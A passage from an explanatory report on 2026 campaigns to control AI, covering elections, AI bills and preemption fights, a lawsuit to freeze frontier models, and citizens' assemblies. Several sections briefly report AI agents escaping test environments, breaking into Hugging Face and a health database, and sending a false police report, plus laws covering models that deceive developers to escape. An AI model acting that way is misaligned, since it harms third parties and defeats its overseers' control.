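Other evidence suggests the effect was small. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. Reason cites an analysis that found Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack. These Democrats may also have done worse because the message was used most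 in the districts that were hardest to win.

Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centres probably did not flip many votes but gave Democrats a useful way to attack Republicans over tax breaks and donors. That seems about right. The issue may have decided a few close contests, but Democrats would very likely have done well without it.

If enough politicians believe that Graham lost her seat because of data centres, they may be more cautious about supporting them, whether or not that is true. So far the campaigners have mostly won promises. Hinojosa has not yet taken office, and a pause in Texas would affect far more construction than any town's ban.

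### Plans for 2028

Humans in Control is preparing for the next presidential election and wants whoever wins to take meaningful executive action on AI early in 2029. Irreplaceable also plans to press candidates in 2028, but it wants Congress to pass a law. An executive order is quicker to issue than a law is to pass, but a later president can quickly cancel it.

The group is focusing on states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries. Candidates spend months there meeting small groups of voters, so a few volunteers can question the same candidate about AI repeatedly. Both parties are likely to have competitive primaries because Trump can't run for a third term, and many contenders will not yet have a settled position on AI.

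Humans in Control finds those volunteers through what it calls a "snowflake" model. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. If ten leaders each recruited ten people, and each of those recruited five more, the group would have 610 volunteers while the staff dealt directly with only ten. But each level depends on the one above, so when a leader drops out, the group may lose that leader's whole team.

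The organisation is legally split into a charity, which pays for education and training, and a second part that can do the candidate-focused work that a charity may not fund. Its work so far has mostly been recruitment, which includes planning a day of public presentations on AI risk for 14 November 2026. It will question candidates later.

The plan suits a small movement better than a general election campaign would, because a few hundred active people in one early state are hard for a candidate to avoid. But getting a candidate to answer is easier than getting a commitment specific enough to check. A candidate who says "I take AI safety seriously" has not committed to doing anything as president. Volunteers would do better to ask which systems the candidate would stop and whose judgement the candidate would rely on to decide.

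### A contest between donors

Critics of these super PACs can argue that they replace public control with a contest between donors. In Bores's primary, people linked to two rival AI companies paid for most of the advertising about AI, which offered little to voters who distrusted both companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules that Public First supports, and OpenAI's president has one in the rules that Leading the Future supports.

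Company-funded support for candidates isn't democratic, because a company that pays to defend the regulators it likes can stop paying when they propose something it dislikes. Candidates still have a good reason to accept the support. Defenders of Public First can argue that refusing the money would leave Leading the Future unopposed, and politicians would learn that regulating AI brings an expensive attack and no help.

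However, money was not decisive in 2026. Manhattan's voters chose a candidate whom neither AI network had backed, and Democrats across the country attacked data centres because their polling showed that voters were angry. Donors have the most influence early on, when they help decide who can afford to run and which versions of regulation are considered. Limiting the size of donations would reduce that influence on both sides, but US courts have struck down such limits for super PACs since 2010.

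Volunteers offer candidates a partial alternative to campaign money. A politician who wins with the help of several hundred local canvassers still owes them a favour, but the canvassers live in the district and, unlike Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, can vote against the politician at the next election.

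## Laws and lawsuits

Elections can give campaigners friendlier politicians, but AI companies don't have to change what they do until those politicians pass a law. In the United States, campaigners have so far been better at blocking bills they oppose than at getting bills they support passed. In November 2026, some of them asked a court to order the freeze that legislators had not enacted.

### How a demand becomes law

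AI first has to get onto a crowded political agenda. A legislator then has to sponsor a bill that translates the campaign's slogan into rules about who must do what. A committee can amend or ignore the bill, and if the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether it gets a vote. In Congress, both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. An agency then needs staff and money to enforce the law.

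Marches and phone calls have the most influence at the start, when politicians decide what to care about, and just before a vote. In between, campaigners need people who can read a draft bill overnight and suggest better wording, and AI companies can afford to hire plenty of people to do this.

Most bills never become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again.

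Blocking a bill is easier because opponents only have to win at one of these stages. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually stop a bill by refusing to end debate. Opponents also don't need to agree on an alternative, whereas supporters have to agree on every definition.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. It included a preemption clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In California alone, the clause threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposed ones, according to CalMatters (2025).

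The clause's supporters had put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, which meant that 41 opponents could not block it. But Republicans held only 53 seats. If all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove the clause, they would need just four Republicans:

47 + 4 = 51

Much of the opposition to the moratorium on state AI enforcement came from state officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general as opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Legislators from all 50 states also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

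The most important Republican was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The clause threatened her state's 2024 law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main champion, that would have cut the clause's duration from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Critics thought the exemptions were weak because the new text still threatened rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

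About a day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined three other senators in proposing an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with even Cruz voting for it. The margin exaggerates how one-sided the fight had been, because senators had no reason to defend the clause once it was certain to fail.

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups was key to the Senate's removal of the moratorium, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Winters's organisation had opposed the moratorium, so he was not a neutral judge. CalMatters put more weight on the slim Republican majority, a few Republican rebels and united Democrats. Both explanations can be right, since the slim majority let a few Republicans decide the outcome,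 and outside groups could concentrate on them.

Blackburn's change of mind is the best evidence that the pressure worked. She gave up a compromise she had negotiated herself, and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported Cruz's complaint that "outside interests opposed that deal". In her statement, quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn mentioned parents and Tennessee's "creative community". But Republican governors were lobbying at the same time to protect their states' powers, and they may have swayed senators whom parents' groups could not. Cruz blamed China and a teachers' union leader, among others, but did not mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

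Members of the public also wrote and called, though there seems to be no reliable count of how many. Governors, attorneys general and professional advocates did most of the visible work, so this was a victory for a broad coalition more than for a grassroots movement. It only preserved the power that states already had, and no company had to change anything because of it.

### Later attempts at preemption

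Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December, and Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later. A president cannot cancel a state's law by order, so the order instead set up a Justice Department team to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

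In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal" that would take away states' tools before any federal replacement existed (Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought its safety framework was the best federal proposal yet, but that such sweeping preemption would make the bill do more harm than good.

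In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. By December, Trahan had revised the bill again, and none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

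Critics of preemption deserve some credit for that, since the sponsors changed the part the critics had attacked, but events also helped. Bullock dates the change in Washington's mood to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking ability. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November Democrats won Congress. Preemption could still return, because companies that sell AI across the country would much rather follow one set of rules than 50.

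### What California and New York passed

California first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. One of the groups behind it was Encode, which Sneha Revanur had founded as a teenager to campaign on AI. SAG-AFTRA also supported it. Leading AI companies and investors opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

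Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |
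| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Wiener had dropped liability for developers, one of SB 1047's most controversial parts, and concentrated on transparency.

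New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act, after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain serious risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law by dropping that ban and making the fines much smaller. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

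SB 53 protects employees who want to report dangers and gives outsiders documents they can use to check a company's conduct. Companies that already published safety plans, such as Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, gave up little, and their rivals now have to publish plans too. But each company still decides in its own plan how much risk is acceptable. The state can punish a company for breaking its plan but can't reject a plan for being too weak.

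The state laws also define incidents narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as death or injury, though the laws also cover models that deceive their developers to escape control. An escape that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported unless the model deceived its developers to get out.

Some of the measures that campaigners lost may return. On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

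### Four bills in Congress

Congress has before it one proposal to stop advanced AI and three to regulate it. None is law.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence for good, and pause advanced AI until a new regulator has safety rules |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Put government testers inside AI companies, set safety standards and allow limits on the pace of development |
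| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to what the marchers asked for. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

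The bill's biggest weakness may be its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Today's best models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so a court might decide that the permanent ban applies to products already on sale. Some supporters would welcome that, but a politician who agreed to ban a future superintelligence might not.

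Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the other three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into new models, and could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, those parts would start in December 2028.

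The bill's sponsors don't claim to be responding to a protest movement. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cites models that escape their test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer cites warnings from experts. The power to limit the pace of AI development is closer to what AI companies' employees requested in July than to what protesters have demanded. But Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, which is what opponents of preemption wanted.

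All four bills would move power from companies to the federal government, which is one form of public control. The three regulatory bills would do much less for people whose main concern is jobs or electricity costs, and none of the four would give the public a direct vote. The use of the bills' strongest powers would also depend on who runs the government. The current president would appoint the official who could limit the pace of AI, and that official could choose not to limit it.

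Democrats will control both chambers from January, but 41 senators can still block a bill, so they will need Republican votes as well as Trump's signature. Trump has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has shown some openness to further safeguards. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Opponents of regulation now only need to block legislation, which is the advantage supporters of regulation had in July 2025.

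### Persuading the British Parliament

A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. Campaigners there face fewer obstacles, but they have to convince the government itself. ControlAI, the London group that wants to ban superintelligence, has tried to do this through individual legislators. Its staff ask for meetings, explain why many experts fear human extinction, and invite each legislator to support a public statement. Members of the public can help by writing to their own representatives.

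ControlAI's statement welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine, warns that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Labour Party had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, so ControlAI could ask Labour members to keep the party's promise instead of adopting a new position. By December 2025 more than 100 politicians had signed, including members of both houses of Parliament and of the UK's devolved legislatures. That is a lot for a small group to recruit, though the Commons alone has 650 members.

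On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published that day, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Britain would promote the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham's language is close to ControlAI's, but several AI executives were saying similar things that month, and the year's incidents would have worried a prime minister even without ControlAI's campaign.

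Burnham has not offered the binding law requested in the statement. Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles before any separate British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill. An international agreement could achieve more than a law in one country that builds few frontier models, but seeking one first also lets the government put off a law it could probably pass.

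### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. They were Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, from the campaign behind the October walkout. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

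The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Courts can order a company to stop such a practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
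- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. Lawyers have used the same argument against polluters and makers of lead paint.

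Much of the evidence is the companies' own statements, which a plaintiff can generally use against a defendant in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that building the models is illegal, since many legal industries are dangerous.

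The plaintiffs first have to prove that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to show that they personally lost money or property. The four groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. That could be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue over money it spends responding to a harmful practice, as long as the spending was not just for the lawsuit.

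A harder problem is that judges often decline to make complicated economic policy, such as deciding whether to halt an industry. The companies can point out that California's legislature has already considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure in SB 53. The plaintiffs can reply that a law requiring companies to publish safety plans doesn't make everything else they do legal. Even if the plaintiffs won, the order would bind only the companies they sued, and a judge would have to define which models were too advanced to build.

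The claims about hacking look stronger than the claims about superintelligence, because the hacking has already happened. The complaint describes AI agents that got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could order companies to keep such agents offline until they are secure, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. That order would be far narrower than a freeze, but it would be binding. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could also demand internal documents, which protesters have no power to do.

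By 13 November no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Appeals could take years.

State governments may have a better chance, since an attorney general usually doesn't have to show a personal loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

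Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking the law, because competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A law that required all of them to slow down would remove that risk.

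## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly would let members of the public, chosen by lottery, make a decision about AI, whereas marches, lawsuits and election campaigns put pressure on the people who already make those decisions. A few governments have held assemblies or similar panels on AI, but all of them have kept the power to make the final decision.

### From the invitation to the vote

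The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* gives their usual size as 50 to 150 people. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a smaller assembly on whether and how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) covers all three weekends of the assembly.

Organisers sent letters to thousands of residents and, from those who replied, picked a group that matched the county's population. They needed to match the group because some kinds of people are much more likely than others to answer such a letter. Matching can't remove every bias, because people who care more about AI are probably more likely to reply than others of the same age and income. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, tried to reduce this kind of bias by also matching opinions. It sent 30,000 letters, got about 1,700 replies, and chose 110 people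 whose level of concern about climate change matched the public's.

The Snohomish members received $500 each and childcare so that people with jobs and families could come. Academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway gave the members evidence and took questions. The members also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers, and some were annoyed that so much had already been decided.

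Small groups then drafted proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to drop any system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time, while others thought the limit should be 5%. On the last day members voted anonymously by phone, and a proposal needed 80% to pass.

Thirty-five proposals received enough support to pass. They would require staff to disclose when AI has helped to answer a resident's email, keep final decisions with humans, and create an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, received 23 of 29 votes (79%), one vote too few to pass.

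KNKX counted 29 members, but National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 began. Some members had probably dropped out or didn't vote, because a 79% result is possible with 29 voters (23 of 29) but not with 40. The sample had been carefully balanced, and losing about a quarter of its members could have upset that balance.

According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, the county council was expected to hold public hearings and then say which of the assembly's proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why. It did not promise to adopt them. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council formally thanked the assembly in July. By early December there was no sign that the council had adopted any of the 35 proposals.

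### Belgium and Taiwan

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen Belgian residents spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. They agreed on nine broad messages to European leaders. But the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March, when the panel was partway through its work, so the members had no chance to shape the law. It is also hard to trace any later rule to the panel.

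Taiwan's deliberation came closer to changing the law. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan* describes the "Alignment Assemblies", online forums that Audrey Tang, then digital minister, developed with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to discuss, by video, what to do about deceptive content online, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. The volunteers strongly supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for an advertisement, and to share the liability if they failed to check. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law along those lines.

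Taiwan went from discussion to law in four months, which is very quick. But the question was narrow and the scams were already a political embarrassment, so Taiwan might well have passed a similar law without the forum. The forum probably made it easier for the government to stand up to the platforms.

### Pull the Plug's demand

Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement that blocked central London in April 2019, did much to make citizens' assemblies well known in Britain. One of its three demands was that the government be led by the decisions of a citizens' assembly. In June 2019 six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, but only to advise, and Extinction Rebellion complained that this was not what it had asked for. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) now applies the same demand, "Decide Together", to how society governs AI and where it sets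 limits.

Pull the Plug wants a binding citizens' assembly on AI. In March 2026 a coalition of campaign groups put this demand to ministers, along with a call for a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The two demands could conflict, because an assembly that was free to decide might hear the evidence and vote against a pause. Campaigners who had promised to respect its decision would then have to accept that result.

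Ministers have not agreed to a binding assembly, and the public has shown little demand for one. A parliamentary petition called for a national assembly on AI and for all its recommendations to be enacted. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. It needed 10,000 to get a written reply.

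It is also unclear what "binding" could mean in Britain, where Parliament can reject any proposal and repeal any law. A government could at most promise in advance to put the assembly's decisions to Parliament and tell its own members to vote for them. That would be a political promise, and a later government could drop it.

A small People's Panel on AI met in Britain around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data (2024), a group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data, presented the panel's recommendations. The panel wanted a global governing body for AI and a British system of governance centred on citizens, but neither exists.

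Pull the Plug said it would set up an assembly itself if the government refused. One seems to have taken place. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug invited people to an open meeting on 5 December 2026 about the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". The meeting was to follow a London march that drew hundreds, according to Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines* (2026). Pull the Plug didn't name the organiser in the invitation, but it was probably the House of the People, a project of the campaign group Assemble, which lists an "AI Sitting" on its website.

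The project's first sitting, on the state of the country in general, gives an idea of what campaigners can manage alone. *The People's Charter*, by House of the People, reports that 85 members met for three days in July 2025. Molly May-Shelton, a co-founder of Assemble, told The Canary, a left-wing news site, that the sitting cost £80,000, compared with more than £1 million for most such assemblies. About 80% of the money went on hotels and transport, leaving roughly £16,000 for everything else.

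This saving makes the assembly less credible. House of the People lets anyone in the UK apply for its lottery, so it draws members from people who have heard of the project and find it appealing. Weighting the draw by age, income and ethnicity doesn't correct for politics. More than 85% of the first sitting agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel. Taxing wealth is popular in Britain anyway, but ministers had not promised to read the charter, and any who disliked it could say that activists had chosen both the subjects and the pool of members.

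### Why Ireland acted and France mostly didn't

Citizens' assemblies with official backing can lead to change, though the backing doesn't guarantee it. A 1983 constitutional amendment banned almost all abortion in Ireland, and most politicians preferred to avoid the subject. In 2016 the government gave it to an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge. After five weekends, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64% supported access to abortion without having to give a reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee accepted most of the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

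Irish politicians set up the citizens' assembly, reviewed its work and called the referendum, and campaigners had spent decades changing minds. The Fulcrum's *90% of Americans wanted background checks. The Senate said no* (2026) is therefore not quite right to argue that Ireland broke a stalemate of 35 years so quickly because it left politicians out. The assembly did show nervous politicians that ordinary people, after hearing both sides, would go further than most of them had dared to.

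In 2019, after months of protests set off by a fuel tax, France gathered 150 citizens and asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 straight away, and ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many of the others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. Members rated the government's response to their work at about 3 out of 10 on average.

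The Irish assembly's main question had a yes or no answer, few businesses stood to lose money, and the amendment could be changed only by referendum. The French assembly produced a long list of proposals, and almost every one had its own opponents, including airlines, carmakers and builders, who could lobby against it separately after the assembly ended.

An assembly on AI would start much closer to the French position, with many possible rules to consider and some very rich companies that would dislike them. Its organisers could improve its chances by asking one question whose answer would be hard to water down, such as whether a company should need a licence before it trains a more capable model. Pull the Plug's aim of letting people decide what role AI plays in their lives is far broader.

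### Should a hundred strangers decide?

One argument for assemblies is that members get days to study a subject that most voters, and many legislators, have never had a chance to look at properly. Another is that members are independent, because they have no campaign to fund and no seat to keep. That independence is appealing after a year in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily on elections.

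Some people who worry about AI think binding assemblies would be a disaster, because much of the public has been so wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. That evidence comes from polls, which record what people think before they study a question. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors that President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap. After about a month of study, 59.5% voted to finish them, and Moon gave way. His decision shows that a government can keep its word to an assembly when the answer is inconvenient, but not that it would do so against its most valuable companies.

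The objection that assemblies lack a mandate is harder to answer. Voters don't elect an assembly's members and can't remove them if they get it wrong. Supporters often compare assemblies to juries, but juries apply laws made by elected politicians, whereas Pull the Plug wants its assemblies to settle policy. Ireland addressed this by letting everyone vote at the end. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, although the government had altered the wording. An assembly followed by a referendum therefore seems easier to defend than one whose decision is final.

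Whoever picks the question and the speakers also has a lot of influence. In Snohomish County, Jessica Rhodes, a primary school worker, said facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their spare time and got them into the final report as an appendix. The county sent no staff to give evidence, saying it wanted to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for county staff without hearing from them. Belgium's German-speaking community has a partial remedy. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens drawn by lot has chosen the subjects for its assemblies and checked what parliament does with the results.

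Citizens' assemblies are also slow. Ireland took about a year and a half to get from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum, long enough for several generations of AI models to come out. Legislatures are slow too, and Taiwan showed that a narrow question can be handled faster. A standing assembly would save the months it takes to set one up, but it would still do better to decide how much risk is acceptable than to rule on particular models, which might be out of date by the time it voted.

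A national citizens' assembly outside the United States has no authority over what American companies train there. It could recommend conditions for selling AI in its own country, as Taiwan set conditions for platforms that carry advertisements, but those would do little about a danger that crosses borders. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, therefore proposes an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation within international AI governance, has a similar but more modest aim. Independence from governments would make a global assembly's decisions more trustworthy, but only governments could enforce them, and the United States and China would have to take part.

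### Participation as publicity

An assembly can also do harm if its sponsor wants the appearance of consent. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) calls this "participation-washing", which means inviting people to take part without giving them power over the decision or following up on what they say. The paper argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, like a city's streets, and that the people who live with it should help set its goals and decide which risks are acceptable.

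To distinguish real power from token participation, Mushkani and colleagues adapt planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which rises from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. Their version has four tiers. On the lowest, people are customers who may fill in a feedback form. On the second, companies collect the public's views through schemes they own. Governments run the third tier, and citizens have control on the fourth. They warn that conflicts of interest can persist in company-run schemes because the firm still controls the training data and how the model behaves.

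An Anthropic project from 2023 is an example of the second tier. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and trained a small experimental model on the answers. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude. This was serious research and it changed a product, but Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use, and the participants had no say in whether it should build a more powerful model.

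Mushkani and colleagues accept that in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, technical oversight and legal accountability may limit how much the public can decide. A sponsor can have good reasons to reject a proposal. Good reasons are much easier to tell from excuses if the sponsor has agreed, before anyone votes, to answer every recommendation in public by a fixed date.

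## What earlier campaigns against technologies achieved

The large campaigns on AI are too recent for anyone to know their long-run effects, so organisers and critics argue from precedents. They most often cite the American campaign of the 1980s to freeze nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable, which organised the October 2026 walkout, treats it as a model. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Activists talk less about the European campaign against genetically modified crops, although it came much closer to achieving its aims.

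### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and to start reducing them later. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon, which led to technical arguments, or asked the United States to disarm alone. Forsberg expected that a simple halt binding both countries would be far more popular.

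Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa also drew up a strategy for 1980 to 1984, described by the historian Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", before entering electoral politics. Irreplaceable's plan for 2026 to 2030 follows a similar order.

Activists first put the freeze to voters in November 1980, in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Reagan carried the same districts, so many of his voters must have supported the freeze. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) gives the result by town instead, reporting that the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns.

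Reagan's officials then frightened people into joining the freeze campaign. One said that everybody would survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels to go around" to dig shelters. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, though Macmillan's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, a textbook entry, puts the crowd at 750,000. That autumn, about a third of American voters had a nuclear freeze question on their ballots. The questions, most of them advisory, passed in nine of the ten states that voted on one.

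Congress was harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a rival resolution backed by Reagan. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but with an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow in time. The same month it voted to fund development of the MX, a new long-range missile. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

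Reagan had offered worried voters an alternative to a nuclear freeze, a proposed shield against missiles that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". In 1984 his Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

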